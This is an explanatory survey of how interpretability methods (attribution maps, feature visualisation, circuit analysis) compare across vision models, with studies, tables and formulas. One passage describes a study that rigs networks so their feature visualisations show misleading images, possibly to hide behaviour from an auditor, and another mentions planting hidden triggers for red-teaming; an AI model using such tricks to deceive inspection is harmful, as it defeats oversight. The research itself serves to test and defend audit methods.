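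The attribution method also affects the comparison. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches of a photograph one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. The score is the area under the least-important-first curve minus the area under the most-important-first curve. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27 and the paper's own method scored 0.38. Two researchers who used different methods on identical transformers could easily conclude that one transformer was more explainable than the other.

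A map can score well without finding the evidence in the photograph, because the map itself can contain a pattern that triggers the target class. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), maps optimised without constraints made networks predict the target class even from an all-black image, 93% of the time for AlexNet and 100% of the time for a small ConvNeXt.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) designed a score specifically for comparing models. They divide a photograph into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the class score drops. Their score is the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution map's total for each patch, so a perfect map would score 1. Ranks don't change when a model is more confident overall, so the score avoids the main problem with insertion. They also briefly retrain each model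 on images with a missing patch so that it can handle the gaps.

VGG-16 scored higher than ResNet-50 with most methods, and ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT. Among ResNets, the score fell steadily as depth increased from 18 to 152 layers. Wider layers lowered the score for most methods. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from a batch of images, raised it. More accurate models tended to have lower best scores.

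This is direct evidence that attribution maps describe newer, more accurate classifiers less well than older ones, but it doesn't show that the newer models' features are harder to understand. Even on ResNet-50, the best standard method scored only 0.25. The highest score, 0.80, was for BagNet-33, a convolutional network that adds up separate evidence from small regions of the image. This design makes it unusually easy to score by deleting single patches. If a model uses patches in combination, deleting them one at a time may not reveal everything it does.

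Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed fairly stable across VGG, ResNet and ViT, which seems to conflict with the 0.35 reported by Nishankar and colleagues. But Hesse and colleagues tested three networks instead of eight, none with linear attention, and they measured agreement with the model instead of overlap with the object. Neither benchmark shows which method is best for a new architecture.

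### How models combine evidence

A single map gives each region one number, so it can't show how the model combines them. On the earlier two-pixel image, a model that computes $x_1 + x_2$ and one that computes $2x_1x_2$ both output 2, and integrated gradients gives (1, 1) for both. But if one pixel goes black, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) looked for this kind of difference in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the model's original confidence when the rest were blurred. They then removed more patches from each set and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original confidence.

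| Model | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (a ViT) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

In Swin and ConvNeXt, confidence tends to fall gradually as patches are removed, which Jiang and colleagues call compositional behaviour. The older convolutional networks lose confidence abruptly when part of a set of patches is missing. Newer convolutional networks and distilled transformers can often rely on any of several small sets, which Jiang and colleagues call disjunctive behaviour. The number of possible subsets grows very quickly with the size of a set, so a few photographs with large sets may account for much of the gap in the last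 column.

Attention was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced layer normalisation, which rescales across channels, with batch normalisation in modified versions of ConvNeXt and Swin, the last count fell by about 80%. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the prediction.

They also tested whether models rely on the same regions, by making a heatmap with one model and showing another model a blurred photograph with only the highlighted regions revealed. They adjusted the scores for each model's confidence on the full and the fully blurred photograph. Regions that VGG-19 or the older ResNet-50 relied on were usually enough for every other type of model, but regions chosen by ConvNeXt worked much less well for the older networks. So the older models seem to use a narrower range of evidence, much of which the newer ones also use. This test gives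 stronger evidence of a real difference than comparing two heatmaps side by side, because it measures how the second model responds.

### More accurate models match people less

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient maps from 84 models with the regions that people consider important. The human maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which players reveal parts of a photograph so that a partner can recognise the object. The researchers divided each rank correlation between model and human maps by the agreement between groups of people, so 100% means that a model matches people as well as people match each other.

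DenseNet-121 matched the human maps best, at 38%. The match got worse among more accurate models. A ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet scored only 22%, the same as BagNet-33, which has 63% accuracy. People tend to pick the middle of the picture, and using the average human map for every photograph did at least as well as half of the models.

Poor maps could explain part of this decline. The study used plain gradients for every model. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, plain gradients put 44% of their weight on the object for ResNet-50 but only 30% for ViT. A newer model might therefore use human-like regions that its gradient map doesn't show.

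Another experiment in the study avoids this problem because it needs no map from the model. The researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that people had marked as important, and 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the photograph showed an animal. The models did the same task. Again, more accurate models tended to be less like people in how their performance improved as more of the object appeared. So flaws in gradient maps probably don't explain all of the decline, at least for the models of 2022.

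A poor match with human maps isn't inevitable. When Fel and colleagues trained a ViT to match the human maps as well as the labels, its match rose from 29% to 73% and its accuracy also improved. The better match is unsurprising because the training targeted it directly, but the ViT also became more like people on the animal task, which it had not trained on.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compares networks with recordings from primate brains and finds a pattern that resembles Olah's curve. Among less accurate networks, the more accurate ones matched brain activity better, but the most accurate networks were poor models of primate vision. A network can differ from a brain and still have features that people can describe, so neither study measures interpretability.

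### Can people use the maps to predict a model?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution maps help people predict a model's answers in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a study with 1,150 participants. Each person saw five photographs with the model's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without maps, and repeated the procedure twice. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw heatmaps unrelated to the model.

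Attribution maps helped people predict the answers of a GoogLeNet that had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for those without maps. The gain was smaller on a task with two families of leaves, where people predicted 86% with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and 79% without maps. No method significantly improved predictions for a ResNet-50 that had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong half the time.

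Deletion scores didn't predict which maps would help, and methods with better scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. People can work out the model's rule when a map highlights snow for one animal and grass for the other, but if it highlights the ears of both foxes, they have to guess whether the model uses their shape, their colour or something else. This explanation fits all the tasks, but it is still tentative because there were only three.

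*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people in each. When people saw a bird photograph with one prediction and its Grad-CAM map, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, so the maps did little to help them spot errors.

In a harder task, people saw maps for four possible classes, without the names, and chose the one they thought was correct. For ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly, they chose the right map 51% of the time with Grad-CAM and 38% with BagNet, compared with 25% for guessing. When the model was wrong, they did little better than guessing. BagNet did poorly here even though its maps scored very well in Hesse and colleagues' test. It picks the class whose map has the highest total, so its maps describe its decision accurately. They were still of little use to people, because the four maps looked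 too similar to tell which had the highest total.

### From maps to representations

A class map depends on everything between the pixels and the output, including the final classifier. The models $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ could have the same representation, the pair $(x_1, x_2)$, and differ only in the weights that turn it into a score, but their maps would still be different. So a difference between class maps, even a real one, does not by itself show that two models represent an image differently.

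Attribution maps for foundation models depend partly on what the researcher adds to the model. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have no class scores, so someone has to add a classifier before making a class map, and the map will partly reflect that classifier. For CLIP, the map depends on the caption the researcher chooses. Mapping the activation of a single feature avoids the classifier and shows which parts of the photograph contribute to that activation. But if the map highlights a bicycle's front wheel, the feature might represent wheels, circles, thin spokes or the colour of the tyre. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to see what else activates the feature.

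## Can pictures of what a unit responds to be compared between models?

Feature visualisation can help determine what a feature represents. For example, if a feature that is active on a bicycle's wheel represents circles in general, the synthesised image should contain circles and no bicycle. A researcher could compare these images between two models, but the comparison is fair only if the method works equally well on both.

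### Activation maximisation

The standard method is activation maximisation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write its goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathcal{L}_v(x) - \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_v(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$, $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. For a channel, the activation is usually averaged over all positions. The algorithm keeps the network's weights fixed and starts from an image of random noise. It computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to every pixel value, moves each value a small step in the direction that increases the expression, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

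Without a penalty, the result usually looks like noise, even though it activates the unit strongly. This is partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a unit that responds to wheels also depends slightly on each of the 150,528 values in a photograph, with weights of +0.001 or −0.001 in no visible pattern. Shifting every value by 0.1 in the right direction raises the activation by about 15, which may be more than a real wheel would raise it. Adversarial examples exploit the same kind of sensitivity, and networks trained to resist them give less noisy pictures.

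One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly at every step. Either method also suppresses real edges and fine textures. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that a pattern must still activate the unit after these changes. Some researchers instead search only among the outputs of a trained image generator. The pictures then look realistic even for large networks, but nobody can tell which parts come from the network and which from the generator. Two different units could have similar pictures because the same generator produced both.

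A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated things, such as wheels and cats' ears, and a single picture may show only one of them. Researchers therefore often synthesise several pictures together and include a diversity term in the total they maximise, which increases the total when the pictures differ.

These remedies reduce activation. Fel and colleagues used an established method to make pictures that maximise class scores in FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The average score was 12.4 without random transformations and 3.2 with them. The picture that a person finds easiest to read may activate the unit much less than the picture it responds to most.

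### Why deeper networks needed MACO

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across it to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. The Fourier transform converts pixels into these magnitudes and phases. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (*Feature Visualization*, 2017) optimised the waves instead of the pixels and boosted the broad ones, which discourages fine noise.

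This worked well on GoogLeNet, and on VGG with about a dozen random transformations. On ViT and newer ResNets, Fel and colleagues found that no number of transformations was enough. On average across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ViT's pictures had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs have. VGG's pictures did not have this excess. Fel and colleagues suspect that boosting the broad waves stops working in very deep networks, so the fine patterns eventually take over.

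Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}_v\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

The list $r$ holds the average magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. The random transformation $\tau$ is a crop and added noise. The image can still vary a lot when the magnitudes are fixed, because phases determine where shapes appear. If the crests of many waves line up along a curve, they form an edge there, but if the crests are scattered, the same waves look like texture. People also rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects.

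To test the pictures, the researchers ran them through other classifiers. VGG-16 correctly classified 50% of the class pictures that MACO made from a ViT, compared with 30% for the older Fourier method. They also ran a study with 174 people, using output units from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT. Each person saw two copies of a photograph, with a different part hidden in each, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. MACO's pictures helped people choose correctly, while the older method's pictures were not significantly better than no pictures.

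ViT was still harder than the other two networks overall. This result pools all the groups, including people who saw no pictures, so part of the difficulty may come from the photographs rather than the pictures.

MACO gives every model's pictures the same mixture of broad and fine detail, which removes one source of unfairness but could also hide a real difference between models. If one network relies on unusually fine texture, MACO can't add enough fine detail to show it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a network's spurious features may require pictures that depart from the frequencies found in natural images.

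### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures for every significant layer and neuron of several vision models. OpenAI's announcement gives both eight and nine as the number of models, and the collection later grew to 13. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* lists AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet among the first. According to InfoQ (2020), visitors could see synthetic pictures, the photographs that activated a unit most, and plots of the unit's responses to families of artificial images.

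Every unit on the site had its own link, so if a researcher claimed that a GoogLeNet unit detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, anyone could open all three units and check. The Next Web (2020) quotes the site's aim as "long-term comparative study of these models".

But Microscope didn't say which units in two models correspond. Channel 100 in AlexNet has no special relationship to channel 100 in GoogLeNet, so visitors had to choose their own pairs and could easily pick the ones that supported their hypothesis. (Later methods can visualise one shared concept in several models.)

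OpenAI's announcement of Microscope was still online in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the viewer still works. A smaller independent viewer, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, was also online then. For each unit, it shows a synthetic picture and the ten photographs that activate the unit most, with crops of the regions responsible. It covers only InceptionV1, so it can't replace Microscope for comparing models.

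### Settings tuned on GoogLeNet

OpenAI made all of Microscope's pictures with one software library, lucid, but as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, researchers had tuned the method mainly on GoogLeNet. A newer network's picture may therefore be harder to read either because the unit is harder to understand or because the settings do not suit that network.

The two settings that matter most are the number of optimisation steps and the weight of the diversity term. Zimmermann and colleagues found that good values depend heavily on the model and the layer, and can differ between two units in the same layer. The settings also affect each other, because a larger diversity weight slows the optimisation.

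So for their 2023 comparison of nine models, they chose both settings automatically for each unit. The algorithm runs for at least 2,500 steps and stops once the gradient, averaged over a long window, is no longer shrinking. (Their summary describes stopping by relative activation, but in the detailed procedure the activation determines the diversity weight.)

They look for the largest diversity weight at which the synthetic pictures still activate the unit at least as strongly as the photograph that activates it most. The search starts at 1 and multiplies by 10 until the pictures no longer reach that level, then halves the remaining range six times. If 100 works and 1,000 doesn't, this leaves a range about 14 wide. One batch of pictures takes between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics card.

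The pictures are then comparable in how strongly they activate their units. But the procedure keeps other choices that researchers originally made for GoogLeNet, such as the random transformations. In the human tests, more accurate models had lower scores with synthetic pictures, but there was no such trend with photographs. This could be because the remaining choices suit some models better than others, or because some features are inherently hard to synthesise.

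Zimmermann and colleagues left transformers out of the synthetic part of the study because the standard method gave incoherent pictures and they distrusted the one adaptation that seemed to work. They argue that this adaptation adds so much noise to the image that it amounts to a random search for images that activate the unit. When they reduced or removed the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again.

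### What the pictures show in transformers

The adaptation comes from Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues' *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022). They add up a unit's activation over all patches and penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. At each of 400 steps, they make eight copies of the image, shift each by up to 32 pixels, change its colours and add noise. The noise starts strong and fades to zero by the end.

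The clarity of the pictures depended heavily on the choice of unit. Pictures for the keys, queries and values, which are the vectors that attention uses to decide what to mix, were mostly uninterpretable. Pictures for the 3,072 numbers in the middle of each layer's feed-forward network were much clearer. Ghiasi and colleagues think this is because the network has to squeeze too many features into the 768 numbers available elsewhere. But the 3,072 numbers also come straight after a non-linear function, which is where Elhage and colleagues expect features to line up with single units. The experiment changes both the number of units and whether they follow a non-linear function, so it can't show which one matters.

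Pictures made for 38 transformers of various designs suggest that ViTs build up features much as convolutional networks do, from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones. The pictures from ViTs also had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, so the researchers hid the objects in ImageNet photographs to test whether ViTs make better use of backgrounds. With only the background visible, the normalised top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among a model's five best guesses) was 32% for a Base ViT and 19% for ResNet-50. With only the object visible, the figures were 96% and 90%. ViTs therefore make better use of backgrounds but don't depend on them more. This is a good way to use pictures in a comparison because the conclusion rests on an experiment that doesn't need the pictures.

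Ghiasi and colleagues found features in CLIP that they did not see in ViTs trained only to classify images. One responded to skulls, tombstones, bloody weapons and zombies, and another to many things connected with music. Others seemed to match phrases in captions, such as "from above". These examples don't show how common such features are in either kind of model.

The synthetic pictures alone would have been misleading. The one for the music feature shows a disco ball, and only the photographs of boomboxes, speakers and a performer show the broader category. Another synthetic picture looks like a crowd of people, but the photographs show that the feature responds to repeated objects of any kind. If a foundation model has many features like these, showing only one synthetic picture for each will make them seem more concrete than they are.

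### Photographs are often more informative

The photographs that most activate a feather detector will mostly show birds, so a person can't easily rule out that it responds to beaks or claws instead. A synthetic picture should avoid this problem by showing only the feathers.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this advantage helps people. The experiment used GoogLeNet, the network for which the synthetic method works best. Ten participants saw strongly and weakly activating examples for a channel, either synthetic or photographic, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

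A second experiment with 23 people gave a larger gap, 72% against 91%. With just one example image per channel, the scores were 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels with especially clear pictures made no significant difference.

The test gives photographs an advantage, because the new images that people judge are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. They also note that the task can't show how useful the pictures are for comparing networks. But if synthetic pictures do worse than photographs even on GoogLeNet, poor tuning can't be the only problem.

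### Networks built to mislead

A picture can also be clear and wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified a GoogLeNet so that a unit responds to feathers in photographs while its synthetic picture shows a doughnut. The trick needs a feather unit $F$, a doughnut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. In simplified form, with $k$ a large constant and ReLU replacing negative values with zero, the new unit $A$ is

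$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During activation maximisation, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero, $A$ equals $D$, and the algorithm produces an image of a doughnut. The two kinds of image are easy to classify because activation maximisation starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

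A second method needs no classifier. Synthetic pictures usually activate units far more than photographs do, so the researchers added a component to each unit that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything photographs produce. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the synthetic pictures for all 512 units were then almost identical, and the network's accuracy did not change. Zimmermann and colleagues' tuning procedure would not guard against this, because it requires synthetic pictures to activate a unit at least as strongly as the best photograph.

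Few people will have reason to sabotage a network like this, although a company might want to hide something from an auditor, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. If a synthetic picture for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that synthetic pictures mostly take different paths through the network than photographs do. They also proved that activation maximisation is guaranteed to be reliable only if the researcher already knows a lot about the network.

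The pictures are still of some use. Participants who saw them in Borowski and colleagues' study did much better than chance at predicting responses to photographs. But comparisons between models could mislead, because synthetic pictures may follow natural paths more closely in one model than in another, which would make them a better guide to the first. Running the check on both models would show whether this is so.

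Researchers can also test the pictures in cases where the right answer is known. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 hidden triggers in an ImageNet network, such as a small patch that changes the network's prediction, and asked people to identify them from synthetic pictures. Some methods of making the pictures helped far more than others, and triggers based on an image's artistic style were very hard to find. Planting the same triggers in an old and a new network would show whether a method works equally well on both.

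### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends activation maximisation to more kinds of network and to features other than single units. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one framework to convolutional networks and ViTs, including their intermediate layers. *SALVE* (2025) makes pictures for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), using random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. This lets researchers compare features instead of units, but the pictures are still synthetic images of the kind Geirhos and colleagues warn about.

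Photographs need adapting too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that many early-layer SAE features are active on only a few patches, sometimes just one, so a whole photograph reveals little about what they respond to. The paper instead shows the patches that activate each feature most.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from a real photograph and change one feature in it. Let $h_p$ be the token for patch $p$, $z_{p,k}$ the activation of SAE feature $k$ on that patch, and $w_k$ the feature's direction. They compute

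$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 leaves the token unchanged, 0 removes the feature, and 2 doubles it. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is most active. A separate network, trained to rebuild images from the model's patch tokens, then turns the edited tokens back into a picture. If two features are both active on a bird's speckled breast, the pictures can show that one controls whether there are speckles and the other controls how dense they are.

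To test the method, Gu and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. NABirds is a set of bird photographs labelled by species.

| Evidence shown | DINOv3, NABirds | SigLIP 2, NABirds | DINOv3, ImageNet | SigLIP 2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
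| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| All three | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

The edited pictures helped a little with birds but made the answers for DINOv3 on ImageNet slightly worse. Adding photographs that weakly activate the unit, which are much easier to produce, helped more in every column. People might use the edited pictures differently than a language model does.

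The method also has the same problem with image generators. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 each need a network to rebuild images from their own tokens, and one network may draw fine detail better than the other. If the same edit produces a sharper change for DINOv3, that could reflect how DINOv3 represents speckles or just how well its tokens convert back into pixels.

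## Do different models build the same features from the same circuits?

Synthesised pictures and photographs show what a feature responds to, but two models can compute the same feature in different ways. One model might detect a bicycle wheel from short curves arranged in a ring, and another from the fine pattern of the spokes. To work out each model's circuit, a researcher has to follow the weights back through earlier layers.

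In 2020, a group around Chris Olah at OpenAI began systematically studying individual units and the connections between them, in a series of articles for the online journal Distill. They chose InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) because it has only about 10,000 units, few enough for a group to examine one by one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents three claims as speculative: networks consist of features people can understand, the weights between those features form circuits people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The third claim is called universality.

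If universality holds, researchers could compile a catalog of visual features and reuse it for every new model; otherwise, they have to start again whenever the model changes. A newer model could therefore take less work to interpret just because it resembles an older one that people already understand.

### The curve detector in InceptionV1

The best-studied circuit produces curve detectors, units that respond to a curved line or edge at a particular orientation. InceptionV1 has ten of them in its mixed3b layer, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. They are tuned to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels but respond to a wide range of radii.

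The circuit starts with simple filters for edges at various angles. The next layers combine these into line detectors and rough early curve detectors, which mixed3b combines into the full curve detectors. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that the early curve detectors have "echoes", meaning they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.

The weights from one early curve detector to one full detector form a 5×5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the full detector adds up evidence from short stretches of the curve. If they have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared four curve detectors at 90-degree intervals and found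 that the weight pattern rotates with the detector, so someone who understands one of them understands most of the others too. However, the researchers chose these four because their weights were especially tidy.

The negative weights probably remove the echoes. Suppose each early detector has an activation of 1 for a curve in its own orientation and 0.3 for one in the opposite orientation. A later unit has a weight of +1 from the early detector that shares its orientation and −1 from the opposite one. Its input is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for a curve it prefers and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the opposite curve, and the network replaces the negative value with zero. Consistent with this, the curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes.

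### How the researchers tested it

Many of the photographs that most activate one of the curve detectors show clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks rather than curves. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew their own curves and varied the orientation, radius, colour and fill. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Sharp angles raised it less, but rounding the corner increased the effect. The detectors are also sensitive to barely visible changes in a drawing, which could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

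The researchers made tuning curves, which plot activation against orientation, by rotating images that activate one detector. As the images turned away from the detector's preferred orientation in either direction, its activation fell and that of the detector for the next orientation rose.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the detector. The strongest activations reliably came from curves, but strong activations are rare. When the researchers weighted each activation level by its contribution to the unit's average output, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. This is probably an underestimate, because attribution maps showed faint curves in many images Cammarata had labelled as unrelated.

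Another test is ablation, which means switching off a unit to see what changes. Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* gives the example of a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks. Without it, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The weights show that later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors, and ablating the curve detectors would show how much the network's labels depend on them.

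*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) carried out the most demanding test, which was to rebuild the circuit of roughly 50,000 parameters by hand. A small program set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, without copying the trained values. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial detectors responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, though they handled colour and texture less well. The proposed algorithm is therefore enough to detect curves, but InceptionV1 could still be doing something more, because its curve detectors also have many small, unexplained weights.

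### Which other networks have the same features and wiring?

Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality "anecdotal" and set a high standard for proving it. Researchers would first have to show that the same feature forms in many models, and rule out features that are merely correlated, such as a fur detector and a dog-body detector that are active on many of the same photographs. They would then have to find matching features in several layers of each model and show that the weights between them have the same structure.

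The wiring evidence comes from a less obvious feature. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as where a hummingbird's feathers meet a blurred background. InceptionV1 has fifteen of these units in the layer before mixed3b. For *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), the researchers summarised the weights leading into them with a form of non-negative matrix factorisation:

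$$W_{i,p} \approx c_{i,1}\,s_{1,p} + c_{i,2}\,s_{2,p}, \qquad c_{i,k} \ge 0$$

Here $W_{i,p}$ is a detector's weight on earlier unit $i$ at position $p$, $c_{i,k}$ is how strongly that unit belongs to group $k$, and $s_{k,p}$ is the group's weight at that position and can be negative.

In InceptionV1, one group of earlier units responds to fine detail at any orientation and another responds to smooth areas. If a detector responds to fine detail on the left, its weights from the fine-detail group are positive on the left and negative on the right, and its weights from the smooth group are the reverse. The researchers found the same arrangement in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a version of ResNet-50. In every network, one group responded to fine patterns and the other to smooth ones, and the two had nearly mirror-image weights. This is evidence of a shared circuit, but the number of groups is not,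 because the grouping method returns two whatever the weights are.

| Network | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Feature and wiring | Feature and wiring |
| AlexNet | Feature | Feature and wiring |
| ResNetV2-50 | Feature | Feature and wiring |
| InceptionV3 | Reported without pictures | Wiring, from the layer before |
| InceptionV4 | – | Feature |
| VGG-19 | Feature | Feature |
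| Networks trained on Places365 (photographs of scenes) | Feature | Candidates in AlexNet |

High-low frequency detectors also appear at a similar depth, between 29% and 33% of the way through the networks where the researchers measured it. But the wiring check covers only one step of the computation. For curve detectors, the evidence outside InceptionV1 covers only the feature, not the circuit that builds it. Cammarata and colleagues planned a third article on curves that would compare models, but Distill's list of the series doesn't include it.

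The networks in the table are all convolutional and were trained on labelled photographs. Their common features could come from that shared design and training, so they are weak evidence about what DINOv3 or even a supervised ViT learns. Both features are also simple and come from early layers. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality is true but left open whether these cases are typical.

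In one experiment they did change the design, training a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very badly, but it still learned detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the informative result is that the network learned curve detectors at all.

### The missing curve detectors

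Cammarata and colleagues noticed that the ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. "Double curve" units, which respond to two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers of the network. For the part of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors, the SAE had eight times as many features as there were units. Some of these features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations that had no unit of their own. The network had detectors for these orientations too, but spread them over several units.

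Gorton's SAE split one double curve unit mainly into three features: two single curve detectors and one double. Gorton suspected that the double feature was an SAE error, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened. This supports Gorton's suspicion, although a stronger penalty could also split a feature that the network uses as a whole. Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested the method systematically.

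These results matter for universality because the Distill researchers compared single units. If a curve detector is a single unit in one network but is spread over five in another, a search through units will find it only in the first, and the networks will look more different than they are. Any circuit drawn between units will be incomplete for the same reason. Gorton suggests that circuit analysis based on SAE features, which researchers were already doing in language models, could work for vision too.

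Gorton also found that a popular PyTorch version of InceptionV1 had small errors in one type of layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour. Anyone comparing circuits should check that both studies used exactly the same network.

### Finding circuits automatically

The curve circuit took months of work, so nobody could compare dozens of models this way. Automated methods started in language models, where ACDC (2023) rediscovered known circuits by testing connections one at a time. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues extended automated circuit discovery to vision models and showed that editing the circuits they found could change predictions and make a model more robust. Their method starts from a few example images of a concept and returns one circuit for all of them. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) instead looks for a separate circuit for each concept in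 an image, including concepts that don't correspond to a class.

These vision methods select units or features. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) presents Vi-CD, a method for vision transformers that selects connections instead. A polysemantic unit can belong to several circuits, and selecting connections lets researchers keep only the part of its output that matters for one behaviour.

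Since each attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to the token, Vi-CD can treat an earlier component's contribution to a later component's input as an edge. It limits the number of edges by having all the heads in a layer share a single input. The Base ViT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, then has about 2,000 edges.

To find the circuit for "zebra", the researchers start with photographs that the model classifies correctly. They cut the zebra out of each one and use an image generator to fill the hole with plausible background. The model then processes both versions, and Vi-CD stores what each component contributes. For a component $v$, the input during the search is

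$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

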